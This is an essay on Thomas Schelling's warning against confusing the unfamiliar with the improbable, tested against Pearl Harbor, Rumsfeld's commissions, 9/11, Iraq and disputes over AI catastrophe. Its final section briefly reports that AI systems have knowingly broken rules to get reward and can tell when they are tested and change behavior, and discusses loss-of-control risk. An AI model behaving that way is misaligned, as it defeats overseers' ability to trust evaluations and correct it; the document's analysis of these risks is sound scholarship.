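# Thomas Schelling on confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, and the argument's use about AI risk

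## What Schelling wrote about Pearl Harbor, and whether the record bears it out

Thomas Schelling (1921–2016) was an American economist who wrote about bargaining, deterrence and nuclear strategy, and who shared the 2005 Nobel prize in economics. In 1962 he contributed a foreword to a history of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, the American naval base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, on 7 December 1941. In it he wrote, "There is a tendency in our planning to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." This report calls that claim Schelling's warning. Donald Rumsfeld, twice US defense secretary, was fond of the foreword. People who fear an AI catastrophe (human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or harm of similar scale caused by AI) now apply the warning to critics who find the idea too strange to plan for.

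An unfamiliar danger is one that planners have not seriously examined. An improbable danger is one that the available evidence makes unlikely, as many well-studied dangers are. A danger can be likely even if no one has studied it, so a planner who treats unfamiliar dangers as improbable will sometimes overlook a likely one. Applying this warning to a given case requires finding out whether planners had left the danger unexamined, whether they discounted it because it was unfamiliar, and what the argument would have justified doing. Pearl Harbor was Schelling's own example, but it fits the warning less neatly than one would expect.

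### The foreword

Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote the history, worked at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization. In *Pearl Harbor*, Wohlstetter (1962) asked how a country that could read secret Japanese codes was so unprepared. In her answer, she distinguished signals, the evidence that points to the coming event, from noise, the irrelevant or misleading evidence around it. In 1941 the signals were scattered across several agencies, among many signs of a Japanese move south or into Siberia. Secrecy and ordinary bureaucratic delay kept people from putting the signals together. They look clear today because everyone knows which ones to look for.

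In his foreword, which the business blog SKMurphy (2018) excerpts at length, Schelling denied that Washington had been asleep before Pearl Harbor. He thought few governments had ever been more expectant, but "We just expected wrong." In his account, officials had worked so hard on the Japanese moves that seemed obvious that they failed to hedge against the one Japan made. He attributed the failure less to a lack of skill in reading signals than to "a poverty of expectations", by which he meant attending to a few familiar dangers and neglecting the rest.

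Schelling's warning describes a loop. Planners have never looked hard at some contingency, meaning an event that might happen and that they could prepare for, so it seems strange to them. They take the strangeness for a sign that it is unlikely. A busy staff doesn't spend time on unlikely events, so nobody looks at the contingency and it stays strange. Nobody consults evidence about the adversary at any step, so the low estimate comes entirely from the planners' own past inattention.

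Schelling added that "a fine deterrent can make a superb target". The United States kept its Pacific Fleet in Hawaii partly to discourage Japan from expanding. Those ships were also the force best able to interfere if Japan expanded anyway, so Japan had a reason to attack them first. Without that target, Schelling wrote, Japan would have cancelled the raid. He thought the United States had come close to repeating the mistake in the 1950s.

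He conceded that the raid was a long shot, but argued that war with the United States was a long shot too, and that once Japan had chosen war the raid was hardly reckless. Suppose, for illustration, that a planner in mid-1941 puts the chance of war at 20%, and the chance that Japan would open such a war with this attack at 40%. The chance of the attack is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, or 8%, and the planner may well set it aside. If the chance of war rises to 90%, the chance of the attack rises to 36%, and once Japan has decided on war it is 40%, though nothing about the raid itself has changed. A planner who still held to 8% after negotiations collapsed would be wrong by a factor of four or five. War was also a less wild choice than American industrial power made it look. The strategist Jeffrey Record argues that by the autumn of 1941 Japan's alternatives were economic suffocation or the surrender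 of its empire on the Asian mainland.

This is a different mistake from confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable, although Schelling made both points in the same passage. A planner who was thoroughly familiar with the raid could still be using the outdated 8% figure.

Schelling wanted planners to think in less simple terms and allow for a wider range of contingencies. But he recognized that the planners whose views count also conduct alliance diplomacy, bargain with the other armed services, defend budgets before Congress and speak to the public, and that all of this work rewards focusing on a few vivid dangers. They are also very busy. He called this a genuine dilemma of government and offered no solution.

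### The raid of 1932

American officers had thought of a carrier raid on Oahu long before 1941, and had practiced one. Old Salt Blog's *When USS Lexington & USS Saratoga Attacked Pearl Harbor in 1932* repeats the popular version, in which two American carriers played the part of the Japanese on a Sunday morning in February 1932 and scored hits on every ship in the harbor. If that version were right, it would be hard to call the real attack unfamiliar.

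Rear Admiral Harry Yarnell, who commanded the raid, gave a rather different account in *Operations of the BLUE Air Force in Grand Joint Exercise No. 4* (1932). In the scenario, an enemy already held Oahu with about 18,000 troops, and the American fleet had to take the island back. Before dawn on 7 February, the carriers began launching 150 aircraft from about forty miles offshore, in squalls and a rough sea. The pilots struck airfields, anti-aircraft guns and an army barracks, and met only slight opposition. Some of the parked planes they machine-gunned were dummies. Yarnell listed no ships in harbor among the morning's targets. According to Time's *Grand Joint Exercise No. 4*, the defenders had sent columns to guard the coast against a surprise landing.

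The Navy had rehearsed a dawn carrier raid, but as the prelude to an invasion, not as the opening attack of a war against a fleet at anchor. Yarnell concluded that it was "hardly likely" that any nation would ever own enough carriers to risk them against shore defenses when it had other means. He thought an enemy would more probably fly from the outlying islands and keep its carriers out of range. He had some grounds for this, since carriers had to slow down to launch and recover aircraft. A submarine had caught the *Saratoga* doing so that same morning, and three days later the umpires ruled that a bomb had wrecked her flight deck.

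Yarnell had examined the contingency about as seriously as peacetime allows, and he still called it improbable because carriers were scarce. That was a reasonable estimate in 1932, but by 1941 American officers believed Japan had eight carriers. Estimates can go out of date like this even when planners are not in Schelling's loop.

### The estimate of March 1941

Two commanders in Hawaii later came much closer to predicting the actual attack. On 31 March 1941 Major General F. L. Martin of the Hawaiian Air Force and Rear Admiral P. N. L. Bellinger of the Naval Base Defense Air Force signed a *Joint estimate covering Joint Army and Navy air action* (1941). They observed that "Orange", the code name for Japan, had never declared war before opening hostilities. They judged that an attack on Oahu would most likely come from the air, probably from carriers that had approached to within 300 miles.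 They thought such a raid, if made at dawn, had a high probability of complete surprise "in spite of any patrols we might be using", and that a successful one might keep American forces from taking the offensive in the Western Pacific for a long time.

Their superiors had said similar things. The Army Pearl Harbor Board, which took testimony in 1944, collected the examples in the *Critical Period* section of its report. In January 1941 the Secretary of the Navy, Frank Knox, had ranked the dangers in order of importance and probability, with bombing from the air first, torpedoes from the air second and sabotage third. Knox reached Hawaii a few days after the attack, and an admiral recalled that his first remark was that no one in Washington had expected it. In his *Report by the Secretary of the Navy to the President*, Knox called the raid a complete surprise. General George Marshall, the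 Army's chief of staff, had written in February 1941 that the real perils were sabotage and a surprise raid by air and submarine. He told the Board that he did not recall anticipating an attack on Hawaii. The Board concluded that all these men had expected an air attack before it happened and testified afterwards that they had not.

A more charitable reading uses the arithmetic of the invented example. Ranking air attack first among the ways of attacking Oahu is a judgment about the form an attack would take if one came. It leaves open how likely Japan was to attack Oahu at all. Someone could believe that a raid would come by air at dawn and also that it probably would not come. Martin's own testimony fits this reading. He said he had seen no more danger of a surprise attack than his commander did, "with the information we had".

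In *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, the decision analysts Blum and Paté-Cornell (2015) tried to estimate from the planners' papers how likely officials thought various places were to be the next target of Japan's carriers, assuming the carriers would strike only one place at a time. They put Oahu at 6.2% before the news of late November, when talks broke down and Japanese task forces began to gather, and at 9.5% after it. Manila Bay in the Philippines went from 55.3% to 85.5%. These figures are reconstructions, since nobody wrote such numbers down in 1941. If they are roughly right, the raid was unlikely on the evidence officials had but, as Schelling put it, not all that improbable, and a chance of about one in ten of losing the use of the fleet was high enough to plan for.

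### Imagined, or seriously examined?

Schelling wrote of contingencies that planners have not considered *seriously*, so his defenders can reply that officers may imagine a danger, or fly a mock version of it for an afternoon, without working out when it would come, what it would take to meet it and who would have to act. This reply fits the 1932 exercise well, since that exercise posed a different problem. It is much weaker for Martin and Bellinger, who considered the hour of the attack, the number and speed of the carriers, the patrols needed to find them and the aircraft available to fly those patrols. If their work does not count as serious because so little came of it, then every successful surprise confirms Schelling's warning by definition, and the warning no longer helps explain how surprises happen.

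Who had examined the possibility of a raid may matter more, because Washington was no longer considering it. Blum and Paté-Cornell point to a July 1941 Army analysis, sent to the Navy's war planners, that listed the places Japan's carriers might help to seize and left out Hawaii. Japan did not mean to occupy Hawaii, though, so Hawaii would not have belonged on a list of conquests. On 27 November the Chief of Naval Operations sent the Pacific Fleet what he called a war warning. He expected landings in the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula or possibly Borneo, and Japan went on to attack all four. "We just expected wrong" is therefore a little unfair to the planners, who were right about those targets but did not allow for another.

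That is poverty of expectations, and it can occur without the loop, which starts from a danger nobody has examined. Senior people had written this danger down in January, February and March, but by November more pressing dangers had drawn attention away from it.

Lieutenant General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, was most directly responsible for defending the base against air attack. He answered the November warnings by choosing the alert that guarded only against sabotage, and his reasons were different again. He told the Army Pearl Harbor Board that the War Department seemed to expect nothing worse. A higher alert would also have disrupted the training of air crews and the ferrying of aircraft to the Philippines. He had reported his choice to Washington and heard no objection, and he trusted the Navy. He did not cite the strangeness of a carrier raid among these reasons. His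 account is much closer to another part of the foreword, where Schelling described surprise as bureaucratic and diffuse, with responsibility so vague that action gets lost and everybody assumes somebody else is taking care of the problem.

In *Pearl Harbor*, an article for intelligence officers, A. R. Northridge argued that Americans failed to foresee the attack largely out of contempt for the Japanese, whom they falsely pictured as imitators with shoddy goods and eyesight too poor for flying. Foreign observers of the war in China had seen a capable army and air force, but this did little to change the picture. If Northridge is right, Americans discounted the raid because they thought they knew Japan well, which is almost the reverse of the mistake Schelling described. Northridge also recalled a university professor who, on 5 December, predicted an attack that weekend with a diversionary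 raid on Hawaii, using only the newspapers and some experience of Asia. But a lucky guess remembered after the event is weak evidence that the attack could have been foreseen.

### Whether there was anything to see

Wohlstetter and Schelling both believed that Washington had the evidence and misjudged it. David Kahn (1991), in *The Intelligence Failures of Pearl Harbor*, argued that American agencies had never collected the intelligence they would have needed to foresee the raid. Wohlstetter had denied this, writing that the failure "was not for want of the relevant materials", a line quoted at the start of Lyman Kirkpatrick's *Book review of Pearl Harbor*. Wohlstetter and Kahn may disagree less than they seem to, since a government can have a great deal of evidence that war is coming and almost none about where the enemy will attack first.

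Kahn is more convincing, at least on where the carriers were. On 26 November American stations picked up the last radio signals they attributed to the carrier force, which they placed in Japanese home waters. The force then went silent, and on 1 December naval intelligence still placed it there. Blum and Paté-Cornell argue that the silence was informative and that analysts misread it. But it was weak evidence even in their model, where ten days of silence raise the chance of an attack on Oahu within the next week to only 2.5% by 6 December.

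Schelling's defenders can answer that governments collect intelligence about what they expect, so poor expectations lead to poor collection. This is probably partly true. But Martin and Bellinger had the right expectation and still did not get the intelligence. They had written in March that raiders might reach Hawaiian waters without any notice from the intelligence service.

Nobody knew when a raid would come, which limited what Schelling's warning could have justified, because the precautions most likely to work could be kept up only briefly. The natural precaution was to patrol in every direction, as far out as aircraft could fly. Martin and Bellinger said that their crews and planes could do this only for a very short period, so they ruled it out unless other intelligence pointed to a raid within narrow time limits. Full readiness, with every aircraft available and fighters able to take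 off in four minutes, was also possible only briefly. Without spoiling normal training, they could keep a quarter or an eighth of the aircraft at two to four hours' notice, which would have been little use against an unannounced raid at dawn.

Blum and Paté-Cornell nevertheless find that an alert for Oahu was justified on 2 December, despite the low probability of an attack there. This result depends on their assumption that an unwarned strike on Oahu would be 100,000 times as bad as an alert, and they acknowledge that there is only the slightest evidence that officials held such values. At that ratio, a commander should order an alert on very thin evidence, and should do so again the next time. Short worried about how repeated alerts would affect training, and Schelling listed among the ordinary causes of surprise the alarm that people disconnect because it has gone off too often.

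## How Donald Rumsfeld used the passage

Donald Rumsfeld, who ran the Pentagon from 1975 to 1977 and again from 2001 to 2006, is the best-documented case of a senior official adopting Schelling's warning. He began his second term worried about surprise, and was in the building when hijackers flew an airliner into it on 11 September 2001. Officials had taken that danger too lightly, but they overestimated the threat from Iraq, which Rumsfeld helped invade eighteen months later over weapons it turned out not to have.

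### Two commissions

In 1998 Rumsfeld chaired a nine-member commission that Congress had set up to assess the ballistic missile threat. The Rumsfeld Commission's *Executive Summary* (1998) concluded that a country with a well-developed short-range missile industry could fly a long-range missile within about five years of deciding to build one, and that the US government might not know about the decision for several of those years.

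The commissioners' best evidence was North Korea's No Dong missile. American analysts had expected any country to conduct a series of test flights before deploying a new missile, since the United States and Russia had always done so. North Korea deployed the No Dong after what seems to have been one successful flight. The commissioners also found that estimates based only on what was firmly known had lagged behind the real programs by two to eight years. The No Dong case fits Schelling's warning better than Pearl Harbor does, since analysts had discounted a path to a working missile largely because it was unfamiliar. The commissioners explained their method without invoking Schelling, though their full 307-page report is secret.

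Their forecast was hard to test, since the five years began with a decision that outsiders might not notice. The Arms Control Association's *Rumsfeld Reprise?* also raises technical objections. It lists the problems that such a country still had to solve, including staging, guidance and re-entry into the atmosphere, at a time when most possible suppliers had pledged not to help.

Rumsfeld next chaired a commission on the military use of space, and this one did quote Schelling. Its members feared what they called a "Space Pearl Harbor". In the Space Commission's *Executive Summary* (2001), they conceded that an attack on American satellites might seem improbable, even reckless, and then quoted Schelling's warning word for word, including the loop he described.

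The commission's members had some reason to think the danger was unexamined. They wrote that intelligence agencies gave it low priority, and that the government might put off building defenses against a threat it didn't understand well. This fits the loop Schelling described, in which an unfamiliar danger is neglected and so stays unfamiliar. Their evidence that an attack was likely was much thinner. They cited a satellite malfunction in 1998 that silenced 80% of American pagers, a three-hour computer failure in 2000, and a Chinese news report that China's military was studying how to win a war in space. The first two incidents showed how much the country depended on satellites, but neither was an attack. The members also reasoned that since there had been war on land, at sea and in the air, there would be war in space too, which may well be true but doesn't show when. On this basis they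 wanted closer attention from the president, a reorganized bureaucracy and the option of putting weapons in space. Schelling's warning supports studying attacks on satellites, but it doesn't show that weapons in orbit are the right response.

It is unclear whether Rumsfeld chose the quotation. The commission published its report on 11 January 2001, the day of his confirmation hearing as defense secretary. According to the Federal News Service's *Afternoon Session of a Hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee* (2001), he told senators that he had resigned from the commission when he was nominated and had not seen the final text. But he had chaired it for most of its work, and he defended its conclusions that afternoon.

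### The hearing and the memo

Rumsfeld liked to recall another exchange from his confirmation hearings, in which he was asked what he worried about at night. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known*, he said his answer had been, in effect, intelligence, and the danger of surprise through "a failure of imagining what might happen in the world". The journalist Mark Danner quotes this version in *Donald Rumsfeld Revealed*.

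At the January 2001 hearing, Rumsfeld's answer to what kept him up at night was the single word "intelligence". The columnist Austin Bay (2001) reported this within two weeks in *What's Keeping Donald Rumsfeld Up Late At Night?*, and took the word to cover aging satellites, a shortage of spies, lax security and leaders who fail to act on what they learn. Rumsfeld (2004) gave the same one-word answer in *Rumsfeld's Prepared Testimony To 9/11 Commission*, and explained it by the number of America's adversaries, the growing mass of data and the damage done by leaks. When The Washington Times (2012) asked him what kept him up at night, he named "unknown unknowns". It seems that imagination was added to the story some years after the hearing, so the hearing is weak evidence that he had Schelling in mind at the time.

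Rumsfeld's speech to NATO's defense ministers that June is better evidence. He told them that nobody had mentioned Iraq at Dick Cheney's confirmation hearing for secretary of defense in 1989, the year before Iraq invaded Kuwait. He wondered what word that hadn't come up at his own hearing would dominate his term. "It is unlikely that any of us here knows what is likely," he said.

On 23 July 2001 Rumsfeld dictated a memo with the subject line "Pearl Harbor Post-Mortem". In it he planned to tell a future hearing that he did not want to return to the same panel for a modern version of the Pearl Harbor inquiries, going over who had failed to do what. In "The Agony of Surprise", a chapter of his memoir, he cites the memo and Schelling's foreword in consecutive notes, so he connected the two at least in retrospect. He told Morris that he had not been prescient and had just read enough history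 to worry.

Danner is a little harsh in remarking that these worries led Rumsfeld to write a memo and, so far as anyone knows, to do nothing else. By Rumsfeld's account, the military moved ships out of harbors in the Gulf region when threat reports surged that summer. His staff were also finishing a defense review that shifted planning from particular enemies to the ways any enemy might attack. This was a real attempt at the broader planning Schelling had wanted. But changes in Pentagon planning take years to have any effect, and the hijackers were already in the country.

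### From unfamiliar to unknown

In *Known and Unknown*, the memoir he finished in 2010, Rumsfeld explains the categories he is best remembered for. Known unknowns are gaps in our knowledge that we are aware of, and unknown unknowns are gaps that we are not. He called 11 September perhaps the most horrific unknown unknown that America had experienced. He wrote that he had also come across the idea of unknown unknowns in Schelling's foreword. He took its message to be that the country had to prepare for attack by "an unanticipated foe in ways that we may not imagine".

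Schelling's point was narrower, because it applied only to events that people have thought of but judge improbable because they seem strange. Officials knew that Japan was about to strike and that they could not be sure of every target, so by Rumsfeld's own definitions, Pearl Harbor was closer to a known unknown.

The difference affects what a planner can do. Someone who has neglected a contingency can go back to it, estimate its likelihood and either prepare for it or set it aside with better reasons. A government can only keep some general flexibility in reserve against dangers nobody has thought of. The difference also affects blame, since it is hard to hold officials responsible for missing something no one could have imagined.

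### Danner's objection

Danner thinks this was the idea's attraction, and calls Rumsfeld's philosophy "the bare rhetoric of self-exculpation". Danner's argument, published in 2014, begins with how much the government knew. In the summer of 2001 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, thought the warning system "was blinking red". Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, had been asking since January for the most senior officials to meet about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's group. They met on 4 September.

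Danner turns next to the brief that President George W. Bush received on 6 August. "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US" stated that bin Laden had wanted to attack inside the United States since 1997. It cited a foreign report from 1998, which could not be corroborated, that he wanted to hijack an American aircraft. It also said the FBI had seen activity consistent with preparations for hijackings or other attacks, including surveillance of federal buildings in New York. Rumsfeld was among the officials who received the brief.

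Danner then sorts this material into Rumsfeld's categories. Officials knew that al-Qaeda was probably planning attacks in the United States and that these might involve hijacking. They knew that they did not know the date, the targets or the method. They had clues even about the method, since Islamist hijackers had once tried to fly an airliner into the Eiffel Tower. Danner can find no important gap in officials' knowledge that they were unaware of. He concludes that the attack succeeded because particular people, out of arrogance and willfulness, did not take seriously what they had been told.

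Morris had made the same point to Rumsfeld by asking whether imagination had failed or whether it was "a failure to look at the intelligence that was available."

Rumsfeld had given a partial answer in 2004, when he testified that he knew of no intelligence in the months before the attacks that terrorists meant to fly hijacked airliners into the Pentagon or the World Trade Center. The published parts of the August brief are consistent with this. Danner slightly overstates what they contain when he counts two mentions of a determination to hijack aircraft, since one was uncorroborated and the other was inferred from suspicious activity. But the precautions Danner has in mind, such as closer surveillance at airports and a warning to pilots, did not depend on knowing what the hijackers would do with the planes.

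Hindsight is a more serious difficulty, as it is with Pearl Harbor. Several items on Danner's list stand out mainly in retrospect, such as an FBI agent's July memo about students at flight schools. The August brief is different, because intelligence officers had separated it from the noise and given it to the president five weeks before the attacks. Danner admits that we will never know whether acting on it would have stopped the plot. Most of the steps he lists were also the responsibility of the FBI, the CIA or the Department of Transportation, so his criticism applies to the administration more than to Rumsfeld personally.

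Danner is right on the main point, and Rumsfeld's own testimony makes it hard to call al-Qaeda an unanticipated enemy. Rumsfeld told the inquiry that White House staff had been working since March 2001 on a strategy to eliminate al-Qaeda, and that in June he had reminded NATO ministers how easily terrorists could strike people where they lived and worked.

Danner is less convincing when he treats "poverty of expectations" and willful neglect as alternatives, because a failure can involve both. He reports that senior officials preferred to think about Saddam Hussein and a rising China, and that some of them, including several in Rumsfeld's Pentagon, suspected bin Laden of faking his preparations to distract them from Iraq. That is poverty of expectations in Schelling's sense. Danner objects to Rumsfeld's use of the foreword but does not argue that Schelling was wrong about Pearl Harbor.

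### Iraq

Rumsfeld made his remark about unknown unknowns at a press briefing in early 2002, after a journalist said that reports showed no direct link between Saddam Hussein's government and terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Rumsfeld replied that reports of something not having happened always interested him, then spoke about the limits of human knowledge. He traced the idea to the missile commission, whose members had noticed intelligence officers treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it was not happening.

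A review of Morris's film for the Foreign Policy Association connects this habit of mind to the Iraq war. The reviewer thinks that a fear of failing to imagine the next attack drove Rumsfeld's view of the world. Together with his maxim that "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", this fear let him treat Iraqi weapons as a threat although nobody had found any. The reviewer blames Rumsfeld's outlook and does not mention Schelling. The reviewer also describes the war as politically driven. If so, the reasoning about imagination may have done more to defend the decision than to produce it. The Arms Control Association's article calls the 1998 missile report a harbinger of Iraq because the commissioners had dismissed intelligence professionals' ability to monitor what other countries were doing. The article, too, criticizes Rumsfeld's commission rather than Schelling's foreword.

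The maxim is sound only when a search was unlikely to find its target even if it was there. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a country has a hidden weapons program at 50%. If a search had only a 10% chance of finding such a program, finding nothing should lower the estimate to about 47%. If the search had an 80% chance, the estimate should fall to about 17%. Rumsfeld's commissioners had argued that concealment made searches weak, and for some missile programs their argument had some merit. But the maxim doesn't address how weak a search was, which has to be judged country by country.

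In his 2004 testimony, Rumsfeld also asked the inquiry to imagine a president proposing, before September 2001, to invade Afghanistan and destroy al-Qaeda. He said critics would have demanded a smoking gun, pointed to more immediate threats and warned of a long occupation, which were essentially the objections people had raised to invading Iraq. The comparison shows that a reasonable objection can sometimes stand in the way of a necessary action, but not that the objections were mistaken about Iraq, where the demand for a smoking gun turned out to be well justified.

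Schelling's warning also fit Iraq poorly. The United States had fought Saddam Hussein in 1991, and the missile commission had devoted a section of its summary to his weapons. Few dangers were more familiar to the people running the Pentagon. They overrated a danger they had been studying for a decade, and Schelling's warning about dismissing unfamiliar dangers doesn't address that mistake.

The Rumsfeld Commission (1999) had suggested a safeguard in a letter on the state of American intelligence. It urged analysts to go beyond hard evidence and construct alternative hypotheses about what a foreign government might be doing. They should also send collectors to look for information that would disprove a hypothesis, since specific "evidence of absence" could matter as much as finding the weapons.

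## The argument in disputes about AI catastrophe

Writers who fear an AI catastrophe seem to quote Schelling's sentence rarely, but the inference itself is much more common. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström drew a version of it in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about the dangers of new technology. According to Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a long and hostile review, he argued that a threat to humanity isn't necessarily improbable just because its probability is unknown. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn at length about AI, suggested in *Cognitive biases* that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because it has never happened. Nobody would be left to observe it if it had, so the fact that it hasn't happened is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

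Häggström's and Yudkowsky's points differ somewhat from Schelling's warning, which was about contingencies that planners could have examined but hadn't. Häggström was writing about probabilities that may stay unknown however hard anyone looks, and Yudkowsky was writing about events with no precedent.

### Fearon's question

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, come closer to Schelling's argument. They argue that the United States and China should not race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that races might lose, set off a war, or lose control of the AI it builds. They say people commonly dismiss loss of control as too improbable or too distant to worry about, and give the political scientist James Fearon as an example. Fearon asked how one can constructively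 define something that, "by hypothesis, we cannot currently conceive of". They write that he seems to use this to justify discounting the threat. They reply, citing Häggström's book, that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

Fearon's question comes from his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). The chapter is about whether AI could let one country escape another's nuclear deterrent. He asks the question while defining his terms, and answers that nobody can usefully define superintelligence yet. He calls the usual formula "more of a placeholder than a definition" and proposes to ask what a superintelligence could not do. He wants his arguments to hold for superintelligence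 as well as existing AI, but he found that the definition gave him little to work with.

Under the heading "AGI Calvinball", Fearon explains why this bothers him. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and Calvinball is a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If someone proposes that AGI could take over a country's nuclear command system, one can answer that the country could cut the system off from outside networks. But if they then propose that AGI could brainwash the people who run the system, or the country's leaders, Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do, or that nuclear weapons would even be among the five biggest problems. If people may propose any capability that physics allows, he argues, they can imagine infinitely many threats with no protection against them. The only rational policy would then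 be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary.

When Fearon calls something unlikely, his reasons are mainly practical and have little to do with how strange it is. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time, in thousands of steps that nobody can rehearse together. If, for illustration, there were 1,000 independent steps, each 99.9% reliable, all of them would succeed only about 37% of the time. The rival could also adapt, for instance by smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory in advance.

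The charge against Fearon is therefore unfair to the question that Rendall and colleagues quote. Fearon adopts a list of five security problems that AGI might cause, one of which is artificial entities that threaten global security on their own account. He writes of that problem, "I do not have considered views". That makes the danger unfamiliar to him in Schelling's sense, but he doesn't call it improbable, so he doesn't make the mistake Schelling described. Still, leaving a danger out of a policy analysis can have much the same effect as judging it unlikely. Rendall and colleagues say elsewhere that any analysis that ignores loss of control is "drastically incomplete", which is a better criticism of Fearon.

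The disagreement makes less difference to policy than one would expect, because Fearon and Rendall and colleagues all oppose an arms race. Fearon opposes it because getting to AGI first would not neutralize the other side's nuclear weapons, while Rendall and colleagues oppose it partly because the AI itself might win. Fearon is not complacent about AI in general, since he expects AGI to help individuals and small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

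The example of viruses supports the modest claim that a threat can be both real and hard to conceive of. But it was chosen after the fact, and people before modern medicine also failed to conceive of many things that don't exist. They were already familiar with the danger of epidemics, and quarantined ships without knowing what a virus was.

### A thousand unexamined scenarios

Schelling's warning is a reason not to call a catastrophe improbable just because it is unfamiliar, but it isn't a reason to give it a high probability. Suppose there are 1,000 catastrophes nobody has seriously examined, and 5 of them are real dangers. Someone who knows nothing else about one of them should start with a 0.5% chance that it is a real danger.

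Now suppose researchers find evidence for one scenario, of a kind that is 20 times more likely to turn up if the danger is real. Say such evidence would turn up for all 5 real dangers and for one in twenty of the other 995, or about 50. Roughly 55 scenarios would then have such evidence, and 5 of them would be real, so the scenario's probability rises to about 9%. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would raise it to about 67%. The scenario's initial unfamiliarity is the same in each case, so the evidence accounts for all of the increase.

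In the example, the starting figure of 0.5% is low because most strange scenarios come to nothing, so it already allows for strangeness. A sceptic who cuts it by another factor of ten because the scenario sounds like science fiction counts the strangeness twice, and would be at about 1% instead of 9% after the first piece of evidence. Schelling's warning corrects this mistake, but it doesn't apply to a sceptic who starts at 0.5% and finds the evidence weak.

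Real disputes are harder, because nobody knows how many strange scenarios are real dangers, or how much likelier a given finding would be if the one in dispute were real. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems have knowingly broken rules to get reward, and that the most advanced ones can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behavior. Such findings are likelier if developers are going to lose control, but we might see many of them even if developers were going to fix the problem in time. People who disagree about AI catastrophe often disagree about how much weight to give these findings, which Schelling's warning does not address.

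Schelling's argument is a reason to investigate unfamiliar dangers, and *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do so. It sorts catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have occurred. One team would write detailed scenarios, moving events from the first group to the second. Insurance underwriters, working separately, would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and the damage it would do. The proposal is meant to temper overreaction as well as complacency, since a vague fear may look less likely once someone spells out how it would happen.

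Their model is an exercise that the US government sets for insurers under its terrorism insurance program. The scenario is a car bomb packed with radioactive caesium that explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 in the morning, and even the wind speed is specified. Insurers have to estimate only what they would lose if the bomb went off, not how likely that is, which for AI is the harder part. An underwriter can estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event, but has no record of claims to check the estimate against.

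Carpenter and colleagues also describe a RAND exercise, published in 2024, in which researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. In this case, researchers examined an unfamiliar danger and lowered their estimate of it. The result applies to the models of that time, and researchers would have to repeat the exercise as models improve.

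### Other reasons for doubt

Some critics do seem to dismiss the risk of AI catastrophe because it has no precedent. The philosopher Huw Price, who has held senior posts at two Cambridge centers that study such risks, collects examples in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). An editorial in the journal Nature that year contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks. The Washington Post described extinction by AI as a purely hypothetical risk. Every catastrophe is hypothetical until it happens, so calling one hypothetical gives no information about how probable it is.

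Other sceptics give reasons that don't depend on the danger being unfamiliar. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish the invention of an AI product from its diffusion, meaning its adoption across society. They argue that diffusion is slow where mistakes are dangerous, and that a disruptive technology may require changes to companies, social norms and laws. If they are right, people will have time to notice trouble and respond. Evidence could confirm or refute this claim about how technology spreads.

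Their point is stronger for some dangers than for others. A hospital may take years to trust an AI system with its patients, but an AI company can use a new model in its own research immediately. Rendall and colleagues think that AI coding agents may already be starting a cycle in which AI helps to build better AI. That cycle could go a long way before the rest of society had adopted much AI. They also acknowledge doubts about such a runaway cycle, including the philosopher David Thorstad's arguments against it.

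The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes both kinds of objection in an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). She calls the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". If she had only called it speculative, one could reply with Schelling's point about confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable. But she adds that she doesn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, and answering that requires an argument about how AI systems come by their goals. Rendall and colleagues reply that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral views, and that an AI might recognize those views without acting on them.

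It is also hard to argue that AI catastrophe in general has gone unexamined. Price noted in 2023 that the question had already reached the White House and Downing Street. Particular routes to catastrophe may still be unfamiliar, and many officials may never have looked closely at any of them. But a critic who has read the arguments and rejected them isn't confusing the unfamiliar with the improbable.

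### How unlikely is unlikely enough?

Price has a reply that would work even if the sceptics' estimates were right. He argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this rule when they treat people for suspected heart attacks, even though many turn out not to be having one. Under this rule, someone who wants to set aside a risk of extinction needs a much better case than someone who wants to study it. Price says he isn't taking a side on how large the risk is.

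His main historical example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its rubber seals could fail in the cold. The engineers had foreseen the problem months earlier, so the example has little to do with unfamiliarity. It is closer to Danner's account of September 2001, when officials had a warning and didn't act on it.

For AI, Price suggests borrowing a standard from commercial aviation, which he reckons has about one serious accident in every 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk. It is crude partly because aviation risk can be measured per flight, while AI development has no such natural unit. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, shows why the unit matters. He reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction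 from AI development as a whole. If companies instead accepted a 2% risk for each new model, the chance of survival would fall below half after 35 releases.

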